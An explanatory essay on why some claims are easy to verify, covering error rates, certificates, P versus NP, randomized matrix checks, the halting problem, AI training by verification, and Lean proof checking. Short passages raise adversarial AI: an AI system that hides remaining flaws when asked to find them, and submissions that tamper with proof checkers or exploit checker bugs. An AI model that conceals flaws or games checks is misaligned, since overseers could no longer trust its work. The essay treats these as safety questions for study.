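# Why some claims can be checked cleanly and others cannot: mathematics, code and computation compared with news, history and motive

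## What it means to check a claim

Checking a claim means putting it through a procedure that ends in acceptance or rejection. For some claims, a stranger could repeat the procedure and get the same result. A computer can go through a formal proof line by line, a programmer can run a program on test inputs, and an analyst can redo a calculation. For other claims, people must rely on witnesses, documents, physical remains and their own judgement, as when a reporter tries to find out who fired first at a demonstration, a historian asks why a war began, or a jury decides what the accused intended. The contrast between mathematics, code and computation on one side and news, history and motive on the other is real but less sharp than it looks, and explaining where it fails requires a few terms.

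### The basic terms

A *claim* is a statement that someone puts forward as true. When a cashier holds a banknote under a lamp, the claim is that the central bank printed the note. The *checker* is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects the claim, in this case the cashier with the lamp. The *verdict* is the acceptance or rejection. A *false acceptance* occurs when the checker accepts a false claim, as when the cashier takes a forgery. A *false rejection* occurs when the checker rejects a true claim, as when the cashier refuses a genuine note that has been through the wash.

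The *trust base* is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be right: the lamp, the cashier's eyesight, and the bank's leaflet on what a genuine note looks like. The leaflet is the *specification*, the exact statement the cashier compares the note against. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the cashier checked and what somebody claimed or wanted. Here, the cashier checked that a strip glows, which doesn't establish the claim that the central bank printed the note, because a good forger can make a strip that glows.

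A specification gap appears wherever a precise check stands in for a vaguer goal. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sorts tasks by how much effort it takes to check them, and lists "does this code pass a specific test" among the easy ones and "does this code fulfil its specification" among the hard ones. A programmer who runs the test and reports that the code fulfils its specification is claiming more than the test showed. Governments also use precise measures in place of vaguer goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes how the Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer price index, so that increases would be automatic instead of depending on political bargaining. Two statisticians with the same price data and the same formula will get the same index. But as the philosopher Julian Reiss has pointed out, the index assumes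 that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, and recalculating the index doesn't test that assumption.

### The features of a clean check

A *clean check* follows a fixed public procedure, gives the same verdict whoever runs it, has a small known error rate and does not rest on the claimant's word. Checking a finished sudoku comes close to this ideal. Each row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Anyone can confirm that they do, including a child or a rival who hopes to find a mistake.

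A solved sudoku is easy to check partly because the claim being checked is fixed. "This grid obeys the rules" means the same thing before and after anyone looks. The meaning of "the economy is doing well" can shift, because someone defending it can switch from employment to wages when the employment figures disappoint. The sudoku check can also be repeated, since the grid stays on the paper and each checker starts with the same evidence. Repeating a check is harder with events, because a crowd goes home and a witness who has told a story twice may remember the telling rather than what happened.

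The procedure is also public. The historian Theodore Porter, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, studied British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers. He concluded that officials turned to published numerical methods because their position was weak. Administrators who lacked the standing to defend an expert's judgement had to show the working in a form that people who did not trust them could inspect.

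A small trust base matters because an error in any part of it can make the verdict wrong. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues) describes a deliberately minimal checker for computer security, where a program arrives together with a proof that it is safe to run. The code that a user must explicitly trust consists of the logic that expresses the proof, the definition of "safe", and the checker. The proof can come from anyone, since a sound checker will reject a bad one. The definition of "safe" is the specification, and if it is wrong, even a faultless checker will pass dangerous programs.

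Finally, a check should not depend on trusting the person who makes the claim. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), an essay on the design of proof software, gives the example of a customer who pays a contractor for a verified operating system. The contractor could cut corners and hide it, perhaps by tampering with how the software displays formulas, so that the statement the customer reads is not the one the machine proved. The essay says that designing against this sort of fraud smacks of paranoia. That seems fair for a mathematician checking her own work, but less so for a customer with money at stake. A separate checker makes the customer less dependent on the contractor, but it is also a large body of code, and it does little for a reader who distrusts computers altogether.

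### What error rates do to the accepted claims

No real checker has an error rate of zero. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims (10%) are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It then accepts 10 false claims and 855 true ones, so about 1.2% of the claims it accepts are false.

Now suppose the checker catches only 40% of the false claims and is otherwise unchanged. It then accepts 60 false claims along with the 855 true ones, so about 6.6% of the accepted claims are false. With no checker the figure would be 10%, so the weaker checker reduces it by only about a third.

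In general, if a share f of the claims is false, and the checker catches a share c of the false ones and wrongly rejects a share r of the true ones, then

share of accepted claims that are false = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

It is easy to forget f, the share of claims that are false. If half the claims in a batch are false, about 9.5% of those the better checker accepts will be false, although the checker hasn't changed. A reader therefore learns rather little from "It catches 90% of errors" without knowing how many errors there were to catch.

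Rejections need the same care. In the original batch, the better checker rejects 90 false claims and 45 true ones, so a third of its rejections are mistakes. The weaker checker rejects 40 false claims and 45 true ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

All of this takes the error rates as given, but measuring them requires a sample of claims whose truth has already been settled by a better method. A central bank can run the cashier's notes through its own laboratory and count the cashier's mistakes. Historians have no comparable way to establish the true cause of a war. We can measure how often they disagree with one another, but we may not be able to measure how often they accept something false. I think this is a large part of why the definition of a clean check includes the word "known".

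### True, objective, checkable, cheap

A claim can be true, objective, checkable in principle, or easy to check. People often confuse these four properties, but a claim can have almost any of them without the others.

The word "objective" is ambiguous. In one sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim is objective if it faithfully describes the facts, so only true claims can be objective. In another, a claim is objective if it does not depend on who makes it. A local may find yesterday's weather in Durham really hot and a visitor from Mexico may find it very cold, but both will accept that it was 21°C. The second sense is the useful one here, and it allows a false claim to be objective. "The Eiffel Tower is 200 metres tall" is objective and easy to check, but it is false because the tower is 324 metres tall.

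In *Searle vs Lawson*, the philosopher Searle illustrates objectivity with the statement that Rembrandt was born in 1606. He writes that its truth can be settled as a matter of fact, whereas the statement that Rembrandt was the greatest painter who ever lived is a matter of opinion. The distinction is sound, but the birth year is harder to check than it looks because no baptismal record is available. Dickey and Jager (2022) explain in *New Light on Family Ties* that most scholars accept the date of 15 July 1606, which the Leiden historian Jan Orlers printed in 1641.

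Schwartz (2005), in *Is the Rembrandt Year being celebrated one year too soon?*, sets out the rival evidence. Rembrandt gave his age as 26 when he registered his marriage on 10 June 1634, and a notary recorded it as "about 46" in September 1653. If his birthday was 15 July, both ages point to 1607. But the registrar of Leiden University recorded his age as 14 in May 1620, which points to 1605. The art historian Irene Groeneweg favours 1607, because Rembrandt signed the two Amsterdam documents himself and she regards the university register as notoriously unreliable about ages. If Orlers was right, the Amsterdam documents put the birth a year too late and the university register puts it a year too early.

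The question has a single correct answer, but the surviving documents do not clearly establish it. Most scholars may well be right about 1606, but their confidence rests on weighing sources rather than on a procedure that would force Groeneweg to agree.

Some claims can be checked in principle but not yet in practice. Ayer (1952), in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, used this distinction to decide which sentences say anything factual at all, but it is useful without the rest of his philosophy. His example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. He knew which observations would decide the matter, but no rocket could yet take him there to make them. In 1959 a Soviet probe photographed the far side, which made the claim checkable in practice but did not change whether it was true.

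Ayer also distinguished conclusive verification from a weaker kind, in which experience makes a claim probable. He held that a statement about the remote past can never be more than highly probable, however strong the evidence, and he thought the same of every statement except tautologies. A standard that demanded certainty would therefore exclude claims about the boiling point of water as well as claims about the causes of wars, so a clean check needs only a small error rate.

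Of the properties that make a claim checkable, low effort is the one people most readily mistake for the others. Cunningham counts both whether a sudoku solution is valid and whether a joke is funny among the things that take little effort to verify. Both take seconds, but people who disagree about the sudoku can look for a row that breaks the rules, while those who disagree about the joke have no such test. Cunningham lists the soundness of a proof written for human readers among the things that take a lot of effort to verify, although soundness is an objective matter.

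A related mistake is to treat agreement as truth. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI systems can most easily learn, lists "objective truth" as a property that makes a task easy to train on, and explains it as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. This may do no harm in training, but it fails as a definition because people can agree for bad reasons. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that could insist that everybody call it fair and kind, and also call this a plain and verifiable fact. A thousand citizens would then all give the same answer if asked. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the people or systems that agree reached their answers independently.

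### What a court could confirm

Economists distinguish between what can and cannot be verified because contracts depend on the difference. *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that whether it rains in your city tomorrow is verifiable, but whether you feel discouraged is not. You can buy insurance against rain because the contract can refer to the rain and a court can enforce it. Nobody will sell you insurance against discouragement, even though you would know whether you felt it, because a court could not check.

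Discouragement is real. In Searle's terms, a feeling exists only so far as somebody experiences it, but a statement about it, such as "She felt discouraged on Tuesday", can still be true and not just an opinion. An outsider cannot confirm that statement without taking her word for it, and she has a financial interest in being believed.

The wording of an agreement can also make a claim hard to check. Moore and Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) starts from the observation that the parties to a contract often cannot describe the possible circumstances in enough detail for a court to verify later which of them occurred. The contract stays incomplete, and the parties may instead include a way to revise its terms as they learn more. A buyer and seller may both know that the work was shoddy and still have no way to prove it to a judge.

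Whether a claim can be checked also depends on who is checking it and the means they have. A contract that runs automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, can check what the ledger records. It cannot check whether a parcel arrived, which an ordinary court could quickly establish.

### Expensive claims and unsettled claims

Claims can be hard to check for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. Some are hard only because checking them takes a lot of time or money. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the made-up example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Once researchers have agreed on which outcomes to measure and for how long, however, they know roughly what study to run, and more money, more patience or a better instrument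 would bring the answer closer.

For other claims, there is no agreed procedure for checking. Two critics with unlimited funds could not establish whether Rembrandt was the greatest painter who ever lived, because there is no accepted rule for combining draughtsmanship, influence and emotional depth into one ranking. Questions of fact can have a milder form of this problem. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are consistent with his guilt, but also with his having used it as a kitchen knife. Somebody must weigh the prints against the other evidence, and if there is no agreed rule for doing so, the verdict rests on judgement.

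Rembrandt's birth year belongs in neither group. A baptismal entry would probably settle it, and everyone involved would accept one, but no amount of spending can recover a record that no longer exists. When a claim is hard to settle, it is useful to ask whether another million pounds would produce an answer, pay for a search that might find nothing, or only lead to more argument.

Claims can also move from unsettled to settled. Early makers of thermometers found that mercury, air and water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points, and they had no true thermometer to test them against. According to the philosopher Hasok Chang, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, they got around this by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with one another, and air thermometers did so best. This gave people a reliable instrument, though not necessarily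 the one that best tracks the real temperature, and a procedure for settling whether a room was warmer than it had been the day before.

### The routes available

The table below shows which methods people use to check claims in six domains. A certificate is extra information, supplied with a claim, that makes the claim quick to check. A second system is a separately built or separately informed checker, and a record is any document or physical trace. An entry means that the method is available in that domain, even if it works poorly there. A dash means that it is usually unavailable.

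| Route | Mathematics | Code | Computation | News | History | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | factors of a large number | safety proof shipped with a program | solution to put back into the equation | – | – | – |
| Proof checker | formal proof | proof that code meets its specification | proof of an error bound | – | – | – |
| Test | trying particular cases | test suite | input with a known answer | – | laboratory dating | – |
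| Re-run | repeat of a computer-assisted step | same program, same inputs | same calculation, same data | repeat of a published data analysis | fresh count from the same archive | – |
| Second system | another proof checker | another implementation | another program | another newsroom | an unconnected source | another investigator |
| Record | – | change history | log of the run | footage, documents | archives, remains | letters, diaries |
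| Witness | – | – | – | eyewitness | chronicler | the agent's own account |
| Expert judge | referee | code reviewer | specialist in the method | editor | historian | biographer, court |

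## Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, often because the answer comes with a certificate, which is extra information that makes a claim quick to check. For example, finding the factors of 2^67 − 1 took years, but checking them takes a single multiplication.

### The factors of 2^67 − 1

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and a composite number is a product of smaller whole numbers. In 1644 the French monk Marin Mersenne stated that 2^n − 1 is prime for eleven values of n up to 257, including 67, and composite for all the others. According to PrimePages' *Mersenne's conjecture*, he admitted that he had not tested them all, and his contemporaries could not either. Mathematicians took three centuries to finish checking his claim, and they found five errors.

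The French mathematician Édouard Lucas devised a way to tell whether a number is prime without finding its factors. *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) recounts that Lucas announced that his calculations indicated 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. He was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which PrimePages lists as prime. Someone reading his announcement could not have told which claim was true without doing long calculations of their own.

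Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, went looking for the factors of 2^67 − 1. He sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers and found nothing, because the smaller factor is about twelve times further along. He then searched for two square numbers whose difference was 2^67 − 1, which led him to

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Multiplying these factors by hand takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Cole's student Eric Temple Bell told a story about the lecture where Cole presented them, and ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) retells it. In the Mathematical Association of America's version, Cole worked out 2^67 − 1, then multiplied the factors and got the same number, all without speaking. When Bell asked him in 1911 how long the search had taken, Cole replied, "Three years of Sundays." Cole's paper gives the factors, so anyone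 can still check the arithmetic, but it doesn't say how long the search took, and for that we have only Bell's word.

The factors are a certificate for the claim that 2^67 − 1 is composite. A checker doesn't have to follow Cole's method or trust Cole, and the factors would work just as well if he had guessed them. The checker relies on little more than the ability to multiply. But a bad certificate doesn't show that the claim is false. If Cole had miscopied a digit, the product wouldn't have matched, but the number would still have been composite.

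John D. Cook gives other examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. A student can check a solution to a differential equation by substituting it back in, even if the method that produced it seemed like guesswork. For some optimisation problems, a large computer can find the best solution along with a certificate that a phone can check. Even the claim that a number is prime can have a certificate, although it is less obvious what that would look like.

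### P and NP

Computer scientists have a general way to describe questions like this. Consider a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number composite?" for every possible number. The family belongs to the class *P* if some procedure answers every question in it quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The family belongs to *NP* if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a procedure can check quickly. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, puts this in terms of a checking relation R, which pairs questions with certificates:

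the answer to w is yes if and only if there is a y with |y| ≤ |w|^k and R(w, y)

Here w is the question, y is the certificate, the bars denote length, and k is a fixed number. A computer can test R quickly. For composite numbers, y is a number between 1 and w that divides w.

Computer Things' *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (2025) uses the example of deciding whether some numbers in a set add up to zero. For the set −31, −12, 5, 7, 18, 40, the answer is yes, and the certificate is −12, 5, 7. A set of 100 numbers has about 1.3 × 10^30 selections, far too many to try one by one, but a checker with a certificate never has to add up more than 100 numbers.

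The *P versus NP* question asks whether every family of questions whose yes-answers are quick to check is also quick to answer. According to Stephen Cook, most complexity theorists believe the answer is no. One reason is that programmers and engineers, with plenty of commercial incentive, have spent decades looking for fast methods for the hardest problems in NP and have not found any. This belief is unproven, but checking is certainly no harder than answering in this setting, because a checker who can answer the question can ignore the certificate.

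This definition of "quickly" is broad. It includes a program that needs n^100 steps, which, as Stephen Cook points out, could never finish even for n = 10. The definition also obscures the difference between answering a question and finding a certificate. A computer can quickly tell whether a number is composite, but nobody knows a comparably quick way for an ordinary computer to find its factors.

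The gap between finding and checking can also narrow as methods improve. Checking a number's factors has always required only a multiplication, but finding them has become easier. Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that in 1970 it was barely possible to factor a hard 20-digit number. By 1994 his method had been used to factor a 129-digit number, despite an estimate in *Scientific American* that this would take 40 quadrillion years.

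### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Some claims are quick to check even without a certificate. One example is a claim about the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply them, a computer takes each row of the first and each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000.

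Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B. The obvious check is to multiply A by B again and compare. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper one:

1. Toss a coin n times to get a list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two answers. If they differ, reject C. If they match, repeat with new coin tosses, and accept C after k matches in a row.

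This takes little computation because the computer never multiplies A by B. Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the claimed product C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 13), so that one entry is wrong. There are four possible lists:

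| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | match |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | reject |

Each round has a one in two chance of catching this error, and at least that chance of catching any wrong C. If C has a wrong entry in column j, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in position j. Switching that position between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two answers in the row with the wrong entry. The gap can't be zero for both lists, so at least one list in every pair exposes the error.

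The check therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/2 after one round and at most 2^−k after k rounds. It never rejects a correct product when the arithmetic is exact, because a correct C always matches. With n = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices by the ordinary method, and the chance of accepting a wrong product is less than one in a million. Faster multiplication methods exist, but the number of operations in even the best known ones grows faster than n².

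The bound holds even if a dishonest claimant designed C to pass, as long as they chose C before the coin tosses. If they knew that the list would be (1, 0), they could put errors in the second column and the check would miss them. Anyone relying on the check must therefore trust that the claimant could not predict the tosses.

### Claims without short certificates

It is usually easier to show that something exists than to show that it doesn't. You can prove that some selection of numbers adds up to zero by finding one, but a thousand failed attempts don't prove that there is none. John D. Cook asks how you know whether you have looked hard enough. The claim "The minister never received a warning" has the same difficulty. One authentic letter could refute it, but it is hard to say what document would establish it.

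Claims that something holds in every case are similar, because they mean that there is no exception. A *tautology* is a logical formula, such as "P or not P", that is true whichever of its parts are true. One combination of true and false parts that makes a formula false is enough to show that it is not a tautology. But many theorists conjecture that no proof system provides short proofs of all tautologies.

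But some claims of non-existence do have short certificates. If every number in a list is even, that fact proves that no selection from the list adds up to 1,001, which is odd. Similarly, Cole's two factors are both prime, so 2^67 − 1 has no divisor between 1 and 193,707,721, and nobody has to try the numbers in between.

A harder problem is whether a computer program *halts*, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a kind of certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. But as Computer Things notes, the number of steps can grow so fast relative to the program's length that this check is not quick in the sense that NP requires.

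No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing's argument starts by supposing that such a procedure, T, exists. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses T to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the prediction is "halts" and halts if the prediction is "runs forever". When D receives its own text, T's prediction about D is wrong either way, so T cannot exist.

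Some programs run forever but have no certificate showing that they do. If every such program had one, a computer could try all possible certificates of halting and of running forever until one passed, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends this result to other questions about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if". No general tool exists that can always determine whether any given program meets any given specification, though lecture notes from Harvard (2021) describe the dream of one.

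Any particular program may still be checkable. For example, a program that carries out ten simple instructions in order, without repeating any, obviously halts. It can also help if someone else supplies the statement to be checked. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make precise the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone has supplied.

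### Wei's account of checking and AI training

Outside mathematics, it is often less clear how hard a task is to check. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how much effort they take to check compared with how much they take to do. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but he says any layperson can quickly verify that it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

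The website example has a specification gap, because a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Wei's categories also depend on which checks people have invented. Before Freivalds's check, someone might have grouped matrix multiplication with the 900-digit sum, as a task that takes as long to check as to do. Wei makes the related point that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases save a reviewer from reading the code.

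Wei proposes what he calls "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. The reason is that training can use the checker's verdicts to reward good attempts. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
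- the check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. Every valid arrangement gives a size for the outer hexagon, so the system can check whether a new arrangement is better than the last.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, have been easy to check and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, and we cannot tell from past results how much worse AI systems would have done on them.

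Wei also claims that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. Factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes looks like a counterexample, because a computer can check the answer in a split second but finding it is practically impossible. It isn't a counterexample to his narrower prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. Factoring lacks the last property, because a guess that is wrong by one digit doesn't divide the number any better than a wild guess. The mechanism Wei describes is plausible, but "law" is a strong word for it.

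### Whether checking is easier in general

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that checking is not easier than generating in general. He thinks people get the idea from problems in NP, but these are defined as having solutions that are easy to check, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program does.

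Several readers replied that this comparison is uneven, because the writer can choose a simple program while the checker has to deal with any program. One gave the analogy of a customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to check, but the customer could ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for a simpler one, or for one that comes with a proof. The customer will reject many programs that do halt, but that matters little if the supplier can easily write another.

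Wentworth replied that asking again is less reassuring when the supplier may be an adversary, because an adversary will look for work that fools both the checking procedure and the person using it. He also questioned the everyday examples that make checking seem easy. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

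Someone checking software for hidden flaws has to look everywhere, because an attacker could have put one in any part of it. But a correct claim to have found a flaw is usually easy to confirm, because the person making it can prove the system is vulnerable by breaking in.

The Harvard notes give the example of a program that searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. An automated tool found that when the ends of the range are 2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,650, the program calculates the midpoint as 1, because their sum is too large for the space that holds it. Finding those numbers required a search, but anyone can confirm the mistake with a little arithmetic.

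The AI safety researcher Jan Leike proposes using this difference in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People cannot reliably find all the bugs in a large body of code written by an AI system, but if a second AI system points out possible bugs, a person can judge each one more easily than they could have found it.

Wentworth and the reader disagreed about how often a flaw would be hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth argued that people would mostly not notice such flaws, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. The reader suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. The reader had also looked at some results from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they were pointed out. This is useful evidence,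 but it is one person's impression of attacks written by humans.

Wentworth's halting example shows that checking isn't always easier than finding. It doesn't show that useful programs are hard to check, because programmers can choose designs that make checking easier. The reply shows that many claims like "There is a flaw here" have good certificates, but it doesn't provide one for "There are no flaws left". Another reader made this point about repeatedly asking an AI system for flaws and fixing them. The system may stop reporting flaws because none are left, or because it has missed some or is hiding them.

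In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth explained why he thinks the question matters. If checking is generally easy, as he takes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to believe, then people can safely delegate a lot of work. A comment on the post objected that "checking is easier than generating" and "checking is easy" are different claims. A task that takes ten years to do and one year to check fits only the first. Another comment argued that a single hard-to-check property could be enough to prevent people from delegating the work of making an AI system safe, if their survival depended on that property.

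Whether a checker can send work back for being too complicated also depends on the subject. A customer can reject a program for that reason, but a historian studying a war has to explain the one that happened, even if its causes are unclear.

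## Mathematical proof and what a proof checker establishes

A written proof is a kind of certificate that readers check step by step. For most of the history of mathematics, those readers were people, and they sometimes accepted proofs that were wrong. In recent times, the people checking a proof were usually a few journal referees.

### What human referees miss

In 1879 the London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted this proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890.

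Kempe removed a region with at most five neighbours, which every map has. He was working up from smaller maps to larger ones, so he could assume that four colours were enough for the rest. When he put the region back, there was a spare colour for it unless its neighbours used all four, in which case he had to recolour some of them. To get rid of a blue neighbour, he took every region reachable from it through only blue and green regions, and swapped the two colours. This turns the blue neighbour green, and it works as long as it doesn't also turn a green neighbour blue.

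In the hardest case there are five neighbours, two of them blue. Kempe swapped blue and green starting from one of these, and blue and yellow from the other. He correctly showed that each swap was safe by itself. The second was safe because a chain of red and green regions walled off the blue neighbour from the yellow one. But the first swap can turn some of the green regions in that wall blue, and Heawood drew a map in which this makes the method fail.

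The four color theorem is true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Mathematicians had earlier accepted a flawed argument as a proof of it. An argument can fail to prove a theorem that is true, which matters again when a computer does the checking.

Some proofs are too long for referees to check completely. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled when they are stacked in a pyramid like a greengrocer's oranges. His proof had about 300 pages of text and relied on large computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported after about four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the calculations.

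The 99% describes the referees' confidence and is not a measured error rate. Hales later led a team that rewrote the whole proof so that computers could check every step, and they finished in 2014.

### Proofs that need no trust in the author

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proof *transferable* if considering each of its steps is enough to convince an expert of the conclusion, without having to trust the author. Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 pass this test easily. A published run of Freivalds's check on a matrix product does not, because readers can't tell whether the author tossed coins or picked a list that hides the error. Readers can repeat the check with their own coin tosses, but then their own run convinces them and the published one adds nothing.

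Don Fallis had argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject probabilistic arguments, since a long conventional proof may well be more likely to contain an error. Easwaran replied that mathematicians as a group have reason to want arguments that others can check without trusting whoever produced them, even if a probabilistic argument would leave its author more confident.

Kempe's proof was wrong, but he had written out the whole argument, so Heawood could refute it without asking him anything. Checking Hales's proof required an expert with more time than his referees had. Proof software avoids this shortage of time because a program checks the steps, and the expert trusts the program instead of the author.

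### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Here is a very small theorem in it:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The part before `:=` is the formal statement. It takes two statements, P and Q, and a proof h of "P and Q", and its conclusion is "Q and P". The part after `:=` is the *proof term*, which encodes the proof. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q, so h.1 proves P and h.2 proves Q. The term puts them in the opposite order. Lean works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. If the author had put h.1 first, Lean would have rejected the theorem, because h.1 proves P and the statement requires a proof of Q in that position.

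Proof terms for serious theorems are enormous, and people rarely write them by hand. They write short instructions, such as "simplify both sides", and other parts of Lean build the term. Bugs in those parts won't necessarily let a false theorem through, because the finished term still has to pass the *kernel*. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component that checks every proof.

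A proof can also rest on *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Anyone could add a famous conjecture as an axiom and then prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the inference is valid. Checking a proof therefore includes looking at which axioms it uses. Most work in Lean permits three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from anything known to be non-empty, and the third makes items equal once they have been grouped as equivalent.

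### Checking a proof from a stranger

Suppose that somebody sends in a million lines of Lean and says that they prove a conjecture. The sender may have changed a definition, added an axiom or included code that interferes with the check. A tool called Comparator deals with these possibilities. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, who use it to check proofs by AI systems, describe four things that it does:

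1. It builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, so that code in the submission cannot tamper with anything else.
2. It confirms that the submitted theorem matches a trusted statement, which someone other than the sender can supply.
3. It rejects proofs that use axioms outside a permitted list.
4. It exports the proof and has the Lean kernel check it.

The second step protects against a sender who redefines "prime" to mean "odd" and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. It also protects against the contractor who tampers with how the software displays a formula, because the statement proved must match the customer's own copy.

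In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced the 17-million-line proof with Anthropic's AI system Claude. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the proof's release that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Separately written checkers also accepted the proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

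*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that a day later dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, which experts had already vetted.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the surrounding mathematics. That admission would have been a reason for doubt under ordinary refereeing, but it made little difference here because the verdict did not depend on his expertise or honesty.

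### What still has to be right

An expert who accepts such a proof no longer relies on its author, but the trust base still has several parts:

- The formal statement and every definition it uses must mean what readers take them to mean.
- Lean's logic and the permitted axioms must be consistent, because every statement would have a proof if they led to a contradiction.
- The kernel must apply the rules correctly.
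- The software that exports the proof and matches the statements must hand over the right theorem.
- The compiler, operating system and hardware must run all of this faithfully.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that could make an invalid proof look checked. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, so it was useful that independently written checkers also accepted it. Breitner recalls a short spike in 2026 of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, many of them discovered because AI models had become good at finding them. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

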